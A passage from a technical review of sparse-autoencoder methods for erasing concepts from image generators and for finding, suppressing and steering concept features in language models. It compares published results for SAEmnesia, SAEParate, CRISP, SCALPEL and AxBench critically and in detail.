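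The results fit this reading of the loss. The highest score for flowers rose from 0.017 to 0.040, so one feature came to dominate. But cats and dogs still had the same top feature at ten denoising steps, as many as before. In another variant, all the features competed for each object label, which eliminated this overlap. However, when that variant removed an object, the classifier recognised the style in only 58% of the images.

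Two methods for language models also use the labels to keep features inactive. *Measuring and Guiding Monosemanticity* (Härle, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025) introduces G-SAE, which Cassano and colleagues later applied to images. G-SAE reserves one feature for each labelled concept and limits that feature's activation to between 0 and 1. Training pushes the activation towards 1 when the concept is present and towards 0 when it is absent.

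Härle and colleagues also measured how far an ordinary autoencoder is from having one feature per concept. Their score is

FMS = a₀ · [2(a₀ − a₁) + G] / 2,

where a₀ is the accuracy with which the best single feature detects the concept, and a₁ is the accuracy of the next best feature once the first is gone. G is 1 minus the average improvement from using more features. A perfect score is 1. For an autoencoder trained on Llama 3, a₀ was 0.75, a₁ was 0.70 and G was 0.79, which gives a score of about 0.34. The low score comes mostly from the small gap between a₀ and a₁, since another feature detected the concept almost as well as the best one.

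*AlignSAE* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) trains the autoencoder to avoid this kind of duplication. In the main experiment, on GPT-2, the autoencoder has 10,000 ordinary features and six reserved for relations such as a person's birth city or university. The reserved features compete, so training the right one to be more active makes the others less active. Another loss term penalises correlations between the reserved and ordinary features, which discourages the ordinary features from representing the same relations.

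When Yang and colleagues swapped one active reserved feature for another, GPT-2 answered the question that matched the new feature 94.8% of the time. For example, it could give a person's university when asked for their birth city. The test was narrow, using 1,000 invented people and a model fine-tuned on facts about them.

### What one feature per concept gains

With one feature per concept, researchers no longer have to search for the right number of features. *SAEmnesia* reports that this cuts the search by 96.67%, from 210 trials (seven edit strengths for each of 30 numbers of features) to 7. This reduction comes from fixing the number of features at one, which is also possible with an ordinary autoencoder. The more important result is that removal still works well with one feature, though each training step takes about five times as long.

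Editing one feature isn't always enough to remove a concept. The original Stable Diffusion 1.4 produced 743 detections of exposed body parts on a set of test prompts. With the autoencoder trained to keep concepts apart, editing one feature reduced this to 47, and editing two reduced it to 9. The ordinary autoencoder reduced it to 18. The training prompts included "naked man" and "naked woman", so nudity, which a user would call one concept, was two concepts in the training data.

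For objects in UnlearnCanvas, *SAEmnesia* reports an improvement of 9.22 percentage points over SAeUron, but the size of this gain depends heavily on which SAeUron results one uses. The table gives scores in percent.

| Method and source of the scores | Unlearning | In-domain | Cross-domain | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAEmnesia | 94.65 | 91.39 | 88.48 | 91.51 |
| SAeUron, published | 78.82 | 95.47 | 95.58 | 89.96 |
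| SAeUron, retrained by Kim and colleagues | 77.35 | 95.68 | 95.20 | 89.41 |
| SAeUron, re-run for *SAEmnesia* | 87.16 | 85.57 | 74.14 | 82.29 |

SAEmnesia improves on the published scores by only about 1.6 points, removing more but retaining less. The retrained version closely matches the published scores, while the re-run does not, so an improvement of around two points seems more realistic than one of nine.

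The advantage may be larger when several objects are removed. After nine objects were removed in sequence, unlearning accuracy was 92.4% for SAEmnesia and 64% for SAeUron, a gain of 28.4 points. However, both models also lost much of what they were supposed to keep, with retention falling to 60.9% for SAEmnesia and 48.4% for SAeUron.

### Pushing the patterns of different concepts apart

In SAEParate, the method of Kim and colleagues, a concept such as "dog" can activate several features, as long as the overall pattern differs from the patterns for other concepts, such as "cat". To compare images, the method first turns each image's grid of activations into a single vector. If the dog is small, a simple average over the grid would mostly describe the background, so SAEParate uses the generative model's cross-attention to find the relevant patches.

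Let a_p be how strongly patch p attends to the words for the concept, and z_p the feature activations in that patch before TopK. The vector for the image is

r = Σ α_p z_p, with α_p = a_p / Σ a_q.

Suppose a dog fills 10% of the patches, and each of these attends to the word "dogs" nine times as strongly as a background patch does. The dog patches then account for 50% of the weight instead of 10%.

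SAEParate scales each r to length 1, which gives a vector u, and applies a contrastive loss. For image i, the loss is the average over all other images j of the same concept of

−log [exp(u_i · u_j / τ) / Σ_{k≠i} exp(u_i · u_k / τ)],

where the sum runs over all the other images in the batch and τ is 0.07. The loss is small when an image resembles others of its own concept much more than it resembles the rest. If a batch contains one other dog with a similarity of 0.9 and one cat with a similarity of 0.8, the loss for the dog is 0.21. If the cat's similarity falls to 0.5, the loss is only 0.003. Because the activations can't be negative, a similarity of zero would mean that the two images have no active features in common.

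Kim and colleagues multiply this loss by a constant and add it to the usual one. They also change the encoder. In an ordinary encoder, each feature can be active only on one side of a flat boundary. SAEParate adds a hidden layer with GeLU, a smooth activation function similar to ReLU, so the boundary can be curved. The decoder stays linear, so each feature still adds a fixed direction to the reconstruction.

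Kim and colleagues trained several autoencoders on an eighth of the data to test the two changes separately. The table also includes a Matryoshka autoencoder. The first three columns of scores are for removing objects.

| Autoencoder | Unlearning | In-domain | Cross-domain | Similarity between centroids |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 58.14% | 96.74% | 97.45% | 0.73 |
| contrastive loss only | 83.82% | 95.23% | 91.55% | 0.71 |
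| nonlinear encoder only | 47.55% | 96.69% | 97.53% | 0.64 |
| both | 95.59% | 96.48% | 93.46% | 0.06 |
| Matryoshka | 81.18% | 95.61% | 91.06% | 0.30 |

The nonlinear encoder helps only when combined with the contrastive loss. Using both reduces the similarity between the concepts' average patterns to nearly zero and removes concepts best. But the contrastive loss alone improves unlearning accuracy by 26 points while hardly changing that similarity, so reduced overlap can't fully explain the better removal. Matryoshka training achieves a similar improvement without labels.

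When Kim and colleagues replaced the attention weights with a simple average over all patches, unlearning accuracy fell from 95.59% to 79.41%, although retention was slightly higher.

With all the data, SAEParate averaged 95.12% for objects, about the same as G-SAE with patch replacement. It also needed much weaker edits than SAeUron, with γ at only −0.1 for nine of the 20 objects. Unless the average activations are very large, an edit that weak does little more than switch the features off, which removed almost nothing with the ordinary autoencoder. The labelled features therefore seem to capture more of what the model uses to draw an object. Weaker edits may also cause fewer artefacts, but Kim and colleagues didn't count the artefacts.

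Training the autoencoder to keep concepts apart makes its reconstructions less accurate. With equal training, SAEParate explained about 78% of the variance, compared with about 83% for the ordinary autoencoder.

### Removing one combination of style and object

SAEParate's largest advantage is in a harder test, where the target is a combination such as "dogs in Cartoon style". The model should stop drawing cartoon dogs but still draw dogs in other styles and other subjects in Cartoon style. Suppressing a general dog feature would remove dogs in every style, so the edit has to depend on both concepts being present.

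Kim and colleagues used the 50 combinations that UnlearnCanvas specifies. The table shows how often removal succeeded and how much survived, in percent.

| Method | Target removed | Same style, other objects | Same object, other styles | Unrelated | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAeUron | 63.00 | 16.98 | 75.84 | 71.90 | 56.93 |
| SAEmnesia, adapted | 81.00 | 59.58 | 11.18 | 54.60 | 51.59 |
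| SalUn | 42.21 | 62.45 | 70.93 | 87.28 | 65.72 |
| SAEParate | 94.11 | 93.49 | 91.66 | 98.82 | 94.52 |

A model left completely unchanged would average nearly 75%, because it would score about 0% on removal and close to 100% on the other metrics. SAEParate is the only one of these methods with a higher average.

SAeUron mostly destroyed other images in the same style, while the adapted SAEmnesia mostly destroyed other images of the same object. SAEmnesia was not designed for this test, so Kim and colleagues adapted it by treating each combination as one concept with its own feature. The assignment loss makes the feature for "dogs in Cartoon style" active on cartoon dogs, but a feature active on all dogs satisfies it just as well. This could explain why only 11.18% of the other images of the same object survived.

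SAEParate's training is much better suited to the task. It treats two images as examples of the same concept only if both the object and the style match. Pairs that share only one get four times the usual weight in the denominator of the contrastive loss, so training pushes them apart more strongly. At least a fifth of every batch comes from the 50 object-style combinations that the method is later tested on removing. SAeUron's autoencoder was trained without such information.

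The comparison shows that labels for the right combinations help a great deal, but it doesn't show that SAEParate could remove a combination nobody had planned for. A simpler alternative might be to edit an ordinary autoencoder's dog features only when its Cartoon features are also active, but Kim and colleagues didn't test this. They did check whether SAEParate depends on the exact wording of the prompts. In a version trained on less data, synonyms and rephrased descriptions reduced the removal rate from 86.2% to 81.3%.

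### Matching concepts to existing features

Labels can also help to choose among the features of an ordinary autoencoder without changing them. He, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *CASL*, train an autoencoder without labels, freeze it, and then learn a linear map for each concept:

Δh = Wz + b.

Here z holds the feature activations and Δh is a change to the image model's activations. Training adjusts W and b so that Δh makes a face smile, for example, while altering the rest of the image as little as possible. CLIP measures whether the image has moved closer to the description. The features with the largest weights in W are the ones CASL associates with smiling.

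The learned map also determines the direction of the edit, so the edit doesn't use the feature's own decoder direction. A successful edit therefore shows that the feature's activation is useful for controlling the change, but it gives little evidence about the decoder direction.

He et al. worked with models that generate faces, dogs or churches, and used 1,000 real images to learn each concept. Their main comparison covers five facial attributes, with 32 test images each. They scored edits by dividing the average change in a classifier's score for the intended attribute by the average change in its scores for other attributes. Editing one feature gave a ratio of 4.47 for smiling, compared with 3.36 for the best rival method. For "big nose", the ratio was 1.06, so the edit changed the nose hardly more than it changed other attributes. CASL had the highest ratio for all five attributes, but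 its lead was far smaller than the reported spread in the results for every attribute except smiling.

A single feature was also a fairly weak detector. In a test where guessing would be right 50% of the time, the best feature identified the attributes with 66% to 76% accuracy. With 16 features, accuracy rose to between 82% and 99%. The attributes were evidently spread over several features, but editing more features made the edits less precise. Since CASL leaves the autoencoder unchanged, it can't repair features that are split or shared.

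### Giving each concept a block of units

*Supervised sparse auto-encoders for interpretable and compositional representations* (El Harzli, Wallner and colleagues, 2026) describes a network with no encoder, in which concept labels alone determine which units are on. Each concept has a block of ten units. If a prompt contains the concept, the block takes learned values that are the same for every such prompt. Otherwise, the block is all zeros. Training adjusts these values and the decoder to reconstruct each prompt's encoding.

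The reconstruction of a prompt with the set of concepts S is therefore

x̂ = Σ_{k∈S} W_k σ(y_k),

where y_k holds the ten learned values for concept k, W_k is the part of the decoder that belongs to them, and σ is an activation function such as ReLU. Since y_k never varies, each term is one fixed vector. The ten units together do the work of a single feature that is either fully on or off. El Harzli and colleagues suggest larger blocks as a way to separate concepts more finely, but in this version they would make no difference to what the network can represent.

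The experiment used about 1,500 prompts for Stable Diffusion 3.5, with concepts such as blond hair, a gun or a boat. The researchers left some combinations of these concepts out of the training prompts and then produced them by exchanging blocks. For example, they replaced brown hair with blond hair in settings where no blond, blue-eyed person had appeared. They inspected more than 50 images by eye, and the hair colour had changed correctly in all of them.

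This suggests that the vectors for different concepts can be combined fairly freely. But other parts of the image sometimes changed too, and El Harzli and colleagues acknowledge that hair colour may be an easy case. The network also has no encoder, so it can't detect whether a new prompt contains a concept.

### What separation through training can show

*SAEmnesia* trains only the autoencoder, so the image model stores concepts such as dogs and cats exactly as it did before. The public summary inaccurately says that the method "reorganizes the system's internal memory" and gives every idea its own labelled drawer. Yang and colleagues are more careful and call their one-to-one mapping "a product of the supervised training objective".

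An autoencoder trained with labels may not show how the model itself organises concepts. Suppose the model's activations are (1, 1) for a dog and (1, −1) for a cat. One autoencoder could have a shared "animal" feature along (1, 0) and two others along (0, 1) and (0, −1). Another could have a dog feature along (1, 1) and a cat feature along (1, −1). Both reconstruct the two animals perfectly. Training with labels favours the second autoencoder, even if the model's later layers use the shared first number to draw a head for either animal.

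Removing dogs could work well even if the edit subtracts part of a direction that the model also uses for cats. The edit changes the activations only where the dog feature is active, so it leaves cats unchanged if the encoder can tell them from dogs. Good retention of cats may therefore show that the autoencoder detects dogs accurately, not that the model represents the two concepts separately.

The lack of overlap in SAEParate is even weaker evidence, because its training directly penalises similar patterns for different concepts. If the patterns also stay separate on new images, the model's activations must contain enough information to distinguish the concepts, but an ordinary classifier could show this too.

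Labels are more informative about the model when researchers use them to test an autoencoder trained without them. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* proposes building supervised features for a particular task and comparing the autoencoder's features with them. If the autoencoder's features control the task nearly as well, labels can't explain their success.

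### Concepts without labels

A method that depends on labels may not help much with unlabeled concepts. *SAEmnesia* argues that researchers can still handle a new concept by finding its highest-scoring feature, as they would with an ordinary autoencoder. Both groups tested this by training on half of the styles and removing the other half. The SAeUron figures are from Kim and colleagues.

| Method | Unseen styles removed | Other unseen styles retained | Objects retained |
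|---|---|---|---|
| SAeUron | 51.00% | 67.38% | 98.36% |
| SAEmnesia | 53.07% | 69.93% | 98.26% |
| SAEParate | 72.60% | 68.49% | 98.40% |

SAEmnesia's results are almost the same as SAeUron's. Its gain of about two points in removal is smaller than the 2.6-point standard deviation between random seeds in its object test. SAEParate improves much more, so some of what it learns carries over to new styles, but it still damages nearly a third of the images in other unseen styles. The unseen styles also come from the same artificial collection as the training styles, so they are a fairly mild test of new concepts.

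Kim and colleagues also show that the labels can be coarse. To remove golden retrievers, they trained SAEParate with two groups, golden retrievers and 13 other breeds combined. It removed all the golden retrievers and retained 77.2% of the other dogs, while SAeUron removed 75.0% and retained 33.1%. Users of SAEParate still have to know the target in advance and collect images of similar things to keep.

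The number of concepts is another obstacle. *SAEmnesia* used 70 and predicts that assigning features could become unstable with 20,000 or more. G-SAE and AlignSAE reserve only a few features for labelled concepts. Unlabelled concepts can use the rest, but those features may still be shared or split. In the block method of El Harzli and colleagues, an unlisted concept has no units.

Scores are also much lower on image models that were not fine-tuned on UnlearnCanvas. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium Turbo, SAEParate removed 71.7% of the targets and retained 60.3% of the other objects, while the ordinary autoencoder removed 43.3% and retained 70.8%. On SDXL Turbo, SAEmnesia removed 63.63% of the targets and retained 45.15% of the other objects. The average of these two scores, 54.39%, is only slightly better than the 50% an unedited model would get. Both groups warn that these scores are only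 approximate because the classifiers were trained on images from a different model.

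## Finding concept features in language models

In a language model, an autoencoder receives one activation vector per token instead of one per image patch, and the methods for selecting features are almost the same. Checking that a feature matches its concept is harder in text than in images. In an image, researchers can see whether a dog feature is active inside the dog's outline. In text, they can highlight the tokens on which a feature is active, but a topic or a formal tone has no outline to compare them with, because it may extend over a whole passage without belonging to any particular word.

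Labels usually apply to a whole text, so researchers have to combine a feature's activations on all the tokens into one number. They may use the highest activation, the share of tokens on which the feature is active, or the activation on the last token. A feature that is strongly active on only one of 200 tokens scores high on the first measure, 0.5% on the second and probably zero on the third.

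Word order also matters because most language models process text from left to right, so the activations at a token can't depend on what follows. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) illustrates this with "The bar closes at 4" and "The bar is made of metal". The activations at "bar" are the same in both sentences, so a feature for pubs could distinguish them only at a later word.

*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham et al., 2023) and *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken et al., 2023) popularised the use of SAEs on language models. Both papers reported features that were easier to interpret than neurons. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton et al., 2024) applied the method to a commercial model, Claude 3 Sonnet. One feature represented the Golden Gate Bridge, and increasing its activation steered the model's answers towards the bridge.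 Later studies have tried to measure how often a search for a given concept succeeds, which a single example like this can't show.

### Languages

Languages are a convenient test case because they are easy to label, and translations keep the content constant. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*, Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues (2025) searched for features specific to each of 15 languages in Llama 3.2 1B, a small model from Meta. They used one autoencoder with 131,072 features for each of the model's 16 layers, about two million features in total.

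Their method, SAE-LAPE, calculates the share of each language's tokens on which each feature is active. It scales each feature's 15 values, one per language, to add up to 1 and takes their entropy, as Takahashi and colleagues did with tokens. The entropy is 0 for a feature active in only one language and about 2.71 for one equally active in all of them.

To be selected, a feature must be active on more than 10% of the tokens and in at least 98% of the texts in some language. It then belongs to every language in which it is active at least half as often as in its top language. For example, a feature that is active on 40% of German tokens counts as specific to German even if it is also active on 15% of English tokens. If it were active on 25% of English tokens, German and English would share it.

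This gave 540 features that belong to one language and 503 that belong to several. They make up about 0.05% of all the features, because so few are active often enough to pass the first threshold. Nearly half of those that pass are shared. The language-specific features are mostly in the middle and late layers, while features shared by nine or more languages are concentrated in the early and middle ones.

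Related languages tend to share more features. Andrylie and colleagues calculated the Jaccard index for every pair of languages and found that English was closest to German. The Romance languages had high values with one another, as did Russian and Bulgarian, while Chinese, Japanese and Korean had moderate values. But the calculation included only the 503 shared features. Adding the language-specific features would lower every value, since such features can't belong to both languages in a pair.

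To suppress a language, Andrylie and colleagues subtracted the directions of all its specific features at every token:

x′ = x + α z_max d

Here z_max is the feature's highest activation in the texts, d is its decoder direction and α was −0.2. Perplexity rose much more in the target language than in the others. This is fairly good evidence of independence, because the edit also applied to the other languages. For example, it subtracted the German directions at every token of French text, whether or not the German features were active. SAeUron's edit, by contrast, applies only where a selected feature is active.

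The same edit to the features shared by all 15 languages had a much more even effect, raising perplexity by 10% to 26% in every language at α = −0.4. English was an exception to the main result, since changing the English-specific features had little effect. Andrylie and colleagues suspect that English dominates the training data so heavily that its features are more finely divided, and that many are active too rarely to pass the threshold.

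Turning the features up can also make the model write in a target language. Starting from an empty prompt, the model wrote more texts in that language as α increased, but more of them were incoherent. When it wrote computer code, it often kept the code in English and wrote the comments and quoted text in German or Spanish.

Some features respond to more than their labels suggest. One Turkish feature also responds to verb endings in Romance languages, and one Japanese feature is strongly active on parts of Bulgarian words. According to the automatic descriptions, two Korean features respond to text about King Sejong and the invention of the Korean alphabet. They must also respond to other Korean text, because a language-specific feature has to be active in at least 98% of the texts in its language, and few of those texts can be about these topics.

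### Topics and dangerous knowledge

A common way to find features for a topic is to compare two collections of text. In *CRISP*, Ashuach, Arad and colleagues (2025) tried to remove dangerous knowledge about biology and computer security from Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B. For biology, the target texts were 5,000 abstracts on specialist virology and the retained texts were 5,000 on general biology. This comparison is demanding because a feature for biology in general should be active on both.

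CRISP first counts the tokens on which each feature is active in the target texts and in the retained texts, and keeps the k features with the largest difference. This removes features that are too rare to matter. It then divides each remaining feature's total activation on the target texts by its total on the retained texts, and discards features whose ratio is below a threshold. This removes features that are common in both collections. For example, suppose one feature is active on 9,000 target tokens and 7,000 retained tokens, and another on 1,500 and 100. The first has the larger difference, 2,000 against 1,400. But if both features are about equally strong whenever they are active, their ratios are about 1.3 and 15, so a threshold of 3 would keep only the second.

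Unlike SAeUron, CRISP changes the model's weights, so it can still work when users have their own copy of the model. Its training combines three losses. One lowers the selected features' activations on the target texts, one keeps the model's activations on the retained texts close to their original values, and one does the same for a small set of harmless sentences about the target topic to keep the model fluent.

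The table shows the results before and after training. The first three columns of numbers are accuracy on multiple-choice questions, and fluency ranges from 0 to 2.

| Model and topic | Dangerous knowledge | Related harmless knowledge | General knowledge | Fluency on the topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, biology | 68.29% → 30.93% | 76.81% → 74.13% | 61.15% → 60.28% | 1.24 → 0.77 |
| Gemma, biology | 55.26% → 29.67% | 55.27% → 54.45% | 46.30% → 46.33% | 1.07 → 0.92 |
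| Llama, security | 40.95% → 29.38% | 54.00% → 53.00% | 61.15% → 58.86% | 1.27 → 1.14 |
| Gemma, security | 33.90% → 27.26% | 39.00% → 38.00% | 46.30% → 46.26% | 1.05 → 0.81 |

Guessing would give 25%, so by this measure little of the dangerous knowledge is left. Related knowledge mostly survives. RMU, a method that pushes the model's whole activation vector in a random direction, reduced Llama's score for dangerous biology knowledge to 34.54% but also cut its score for related knowledge to 67.75%. CRISP's weak point is fluency, which fell in all four cases. Gemma knew little about computer security to begin with, and CRISP lowered its combined score on that topic, which Ashuach and colleagues calculate by averaging all the scores.

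The rival methods don't use features, and the main comparison includes no version of CRISP with randomly chosen features. The results therefore show that the whole procedure works, but not how much its success depends on selecting the right features. The training could also cause the model to represent the same knowledge in directions that the selected features don't detect. Ashuach and colleagues acknowledge that some information may remain, and they leave trying to extract it to future work.

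The features active mainly on the target texts mostly concerned viruses, the spread of disease and similar subjects, while those common to both collections mostly represented formatting. But two of the features selected in Gemma had labels about flowers and financial crises, so a search by label would have missed them. The "flower" feature was also active on texts about viral replication, and the "financial crisis" feature on texts about poisoning and terrorism. Suppressing these two features may help remove the dangerous knowledge, but it could also affect what the model writes about flowers or banks.

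### Knowledge about one person

Virology is a broad topic with its own vocabulary. A request to remove what a model knows about one person is much narrower, and an ordinary autoencoder seems poorly suited to it. Zehavi, Jourdan and Aïvodji (2026), in *Neuralyzing the Trace*, attribute this to the reconstruction loss. If each activation is a sum of uncorrelated parts, the loss is

L = Σ E_j (1 − C_j),

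where E_j is the average squared length of part j, which they call its energy, and C_j is the share of that energy the autoencoder captures. As with FLUX.1, the autoencoder gains most from capturing the parts with the most energy, and the facts about one author have very little.

In a small Qwen model, Zehavi and colleagues compared the three directions of greatest variation in the background texts with the three main directions left in the texts about the target authors after the background directions were removed. The first three had about 329 times as much energy as the second three. Removing the background directions also removes any information about the target authors that lay along them, so this ratio doesn't cleanly measure the energy of the facts themselves.

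Zehavi and colleagues' alternative, SCALPEL, was tested on TOFU, a set of questions and answers about invented authors. For each author to forget, they generated paraphrases, short biographies and other rewritten versions, and translated the texts into other languages and back. This varies the wording but keeps the facts, so the features should depend less on wording. A contrastive loss like SAEParate's makes the feature patterns of texts about the same author similar to one another and different from the background. The autoencoder also has separate blocks for shared and target-specific features, and only the target-specific features are candidates for removal.

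SCALPEL then selects features by how many times more active they are on an author's texts than on the background. It multiplies each activation by the length of the feature's decoder direction, since a small activation has a large effect if the direction is long. One column of the table gives the average ratio for each author's five best features. The other gives how much more similar tokens from texts about the same author are to each other than to background tokens, measured as the difference in average cosine similarity.

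| Autoencoder | Difference in similarity | Selectivity of the five best features |
|---|---|---|
| ordinary | −0.01 | 1.9 |
| contrastive | 0.27 | 4.0 |
| SCALPEL | 0.43 | 24.5 |

Even the best features of the ordinary autoencoder were less than twice as active on texts about an author as on the background, so removing them would also affect much other text. The difference in similarity of about zero is unsurprising, because most tokens in a text about an author are ordinary words such as "the" and "in". Contrastive training makes the representations of even these words more similar when they come from texts about the same author. As with SAEParate, the separation is therefore partly a product of the training.

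The separation is useful for removal, though. At similar levels of forgetting, SCALPEL preserved more of what the model was supposed to keep than the ordinary autoencoder, and it was competitive with RMU. In a test of 50 single features, the more selective ones also tended to give a better trade-off between forgetting and retention. All three models were small, with one to two billion parameters. SCALPEL also works as a filter while the model is in use, so the facts remain in the weights.

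### Writing style

Writing style would be the closest match to the artistic styles that work well in image models, but there is much less evidence for style features in language models. Andrylie and colleagues describe two English features in the last layer of Llama 3.2 1B. One responds to conversation and storytelling, with filler words and repetitions, and the other responds to formal or factual writing, with lists, dates and references.

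GPT-4.1 wrote these descriptions from the texts that activated each feature most strongly. Both features passed the filter for English, so they should be active in nearly all English texts and can at most be stronger in one style than the other. The examples also confound style with content, since the formal ones include passages about government reports and the informal ones come from chats about work. Andrylie and colleagues changed English features only as a group, so they did not test whether either feature alone changes the style.

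A proper test would use the same content written in several styles, as UnlearnCanvas does with photographs, and check whether the facts stay the same when the style changes. Until someone runs such a test, we can't assume that the clean results for artistic styles hold for prose.

### How much the active features change

Some researchers compare all the features active on different phrases, rather than selecting features for a concept. If each feature stands for one concept, adding "yellow" to "shovel" should add features for the colour and leave those for the shovel in place. In *Beyond a Bag of Features*, Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) tested this with 200 nouns, placing up to five adjectives before each. They compared the features active on the noun in sentences such as "This is a shovel" and "This is a yellow shovel".

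Adding the adjectives typically turned off between 20% and 60% of the features active on the bare noun. The loss grew with the number of adjectives and often with the depth of the layer. For example, if 50 features are active on "shovel" and adding "yellow" replaces 20 of them (40%) with new ones, the Jaccard index between "shovel" and "yellow shovel" is 30/70, or 0.43, even though most people would consider a yellow shovel an ordinary shovel.

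Some of this loss would be inevitable with TopK, because any new feature has to displace an old one. But the main results come from autoencoders without a fixed limit on active features. In a toy model with known concepts, sufficiently wide autoencoders did keep the features of each concept when two appeared together, as expected.

Bolik and colleagues found that about 60% of the features lost in the middle of the model had been active at an earlier layer, usually on the noun itself. About 80% of these had fallen only slightly below their threshold. Counting features as on or off therefore exaggerates the change, because a small drop in activation can count as a complete loss. Feature absorption doesn't seem to be the main cause, since Matryoshka autoencoders, which are meant to reduce it, lost features at similar rates. The adjectives also move the noun later in the sentence, which might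 change some features regardless of meaning.

People consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin, but such ratings also had almost no correlation with the overlap between the features for "bird" and those for each kind of bird. Ordinary activation vectors did no better at matching the ratings, though they were slightly better than feature sets at grouping words into categories such as birds and fruit.

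Changes that preserve meaning have a more orderly effect. In *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, Karne (2026) used Serbian, which is written in both the Latin and the Cyrillic alphabet. Switching alphabets changes every letter of a sentence but nothing else. Karne compared the features active on the last token in Gemma 3 27B for 300 sentences in English, Russian and both forms of Serbian. The final column converts the Jaccard index into the approximate share of each set that is common to both, assuming the sets are the same size.

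| What differs between the texts | Average Jaccard index | Share in common |
|---|---|---|
| alphabet | 0.73 | 84% |
| wording | 0.63 | 77% |
| language | 0.50 | 67% |
| alphabet, language and wording | 0.39 | 56% |
| all of these and the meaning | 0.13 | 23% |

An English sentence and its Russian paraphrase share over half of their active features, compared with less than a quarter for unrelated sentences, so these features must respond in large part to meaning. But the rest differ even though the meaning is the same, so a feature set selected from English texts may fit the concept poorly in another language.

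Karne also tested this on individual features. He took features that were active on both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase and had a label describing the content, such as "Olympic athletes". He then checked whether they were active on other versions of the sentence. At layer 53 of 62, they were inactive on 7.3% of English paraphrases, 25.6% of Serbian sentences in the Latin alphabet and 34.6% of the same Serbian sentences in Cyrillic. At layer 16, they were inactive on about 21% of the Serbian sentences in both alphabets.

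The comparison with English somewhat favors English, because Karne chose features that were already active on the English original. The comparison between the two Serbian alphabets doesn't have this problem. He suspects the model was trained on less Serbian in Cyrillic than in Latin script. Suppressing a "disease" feature found in English text might therefore leave much of the concept intact in Serbian, and the feature's label wouldn't show this.

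### AxBench and the choice of features

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) is the most discussed test of whether these features can control a language model. It takes 500 concepts for each of four layers across two Gemma 2 models and tries to make the model include each one in its answers to ordinary instructions. A second language model gives every answer three scores of 0, 1 or 2, for concept presence, instruction following and fluency. The final score is the harmonic mean of the three, so a zero on any of them makes it zero.

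Wu and colleagues also tested whether each method can detect the concept in a text. They measured this with AUROC, the probability that a text with the concept gets a higher score than one without it, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Method | Steering (0–2) | Detection (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoRA | 0.615 | not tested |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| difference in means | 0.239 | 0.942 |
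| SAE, feature chosen by its description | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| SAE, feature chosen with labelled texts | 0.157 | 0.917 |
| linear probe | 0.098 | 0.940 |
| word counts | not tested | 0.914 |

LoRA fine-tunes the model by training a small number of added weights. ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced, learns a single direction for both detecting and producing the concept. Difference in means, the simplest of these methods, subtracts the average activation vector on texts without the concept from the average on texts with it and uses the result as a direction. It beat the SAE features on both tasks.

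Choosing the feature with labelled texts instead of relying on its description raised detection from 0.695 to 0.917, so poor descriptions explain most of the failure to detect concepts. But steering became slightly worse, and the linear probe had the worst steering in the table despite having nearly the best detection. Detection was fairly easy in this test, since counting words did almost as well as the selected features.

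The concepts came from descriptions of the autoencoders' own features, which should have favoured the SAEs because a feature existed for every concept. But a feature with a wrong description could not succeed, because it was tested on a concept it did not represent. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the descriptions tend to focus on individual words and that this accounts for some of the poor results.

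*SAEs Are Good for Steering* attributes poor steering to the choice of features. Its method amplifies each feature while the model reads the neutral words "In my experience," and measures how much more likely the model becomes to produce the words that the feature's decoder direction promotes. This increase is the feature's output score. A feature that responded to the word "primary" had a score close to zero, and amplifying it strongly made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". Moderately amplifying a feature with a high score for "hair" produced a sensible sentence about a girl's hair.

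Features with high output scores were mostly in later layers and rarely responded to the same words in the input. The table shows results on AxBench's Gemma 2 9B test after discarding features with low scores.

| Features included | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| all, as reported by Wu and colleagues | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| all, in the new run | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| output score of at least 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
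| output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

The best results are about three times those of Wu and colleagues, but three quarters of the gain at layer 31 came from rerunning the test, before any features were discarded. The rerun used different instructions, and the model that rates the answers may be inconsistent. If rerunning the test can nearly triple the score, comparisons with other methods' published scores are unreliable.

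When the filter discards a feature, it also drops that feature's concept from the average instead of finding a better feature for it, while the scores for the other methods cover all the concepts. The results therefore show that the output score can predict which features will steer well, but not that SAEs can compete with LoRA on a concept chosen in advance.

Jørgensen and Hansen used human labels to choose features. They took posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their questions with topics such as "baseball". For each tag, they looked for features that were active on a large share of the tokens in posts with that tag and on few tokens in other posts. They discarded tags with fewer than 50 posts and features with a low output score, then kept the 50 best matches per forum.

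For several of the forums, these features steered Gemma 2 9B about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, though not as well as prompting. Leaving out the output score made only a modest difference, which suggests that accurate labels matter more than *SAEs Are Good for Steering* implies. This seems to conflict with AxBench, where choosing features with labelled texts didn't help. The results may differ because Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the best matches between tags and features, whereas Wu and colleagues had to find a feature for every concept. The tags were also simpler than AxBench's descriptions, and prompting scored higher with the tags too.

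The advantage didn't carry over to Llama 3.1 8B, which Jørgensen and Hansen didn't manage to steer well with its autoencoders. Their results also depend heavily on the ratings. When they turned up an "ornithology" feature and asked for the history of Walt Disney, the model described him as a mousey-looking bird who grew up among finches, yet the answer was rated 0 for the presence of the concept.

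Some features fail to steer the model even after passing a test for having some effect on its output. In *Look Before You Steer* (2026), 2.7% of such features at layer 20 of a 9-billion-parameter model did not steer it at any strength tested, compared with 46% at layer 36. Taking only the highest-scoring features may also leave out useful ones. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that features pointing in a similar direction to a probe for the concept often steer about as well as the top-ranked ones, and suggests adding them in case the autoencoder has split the concept among several features.

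## How the search fails and how to notice

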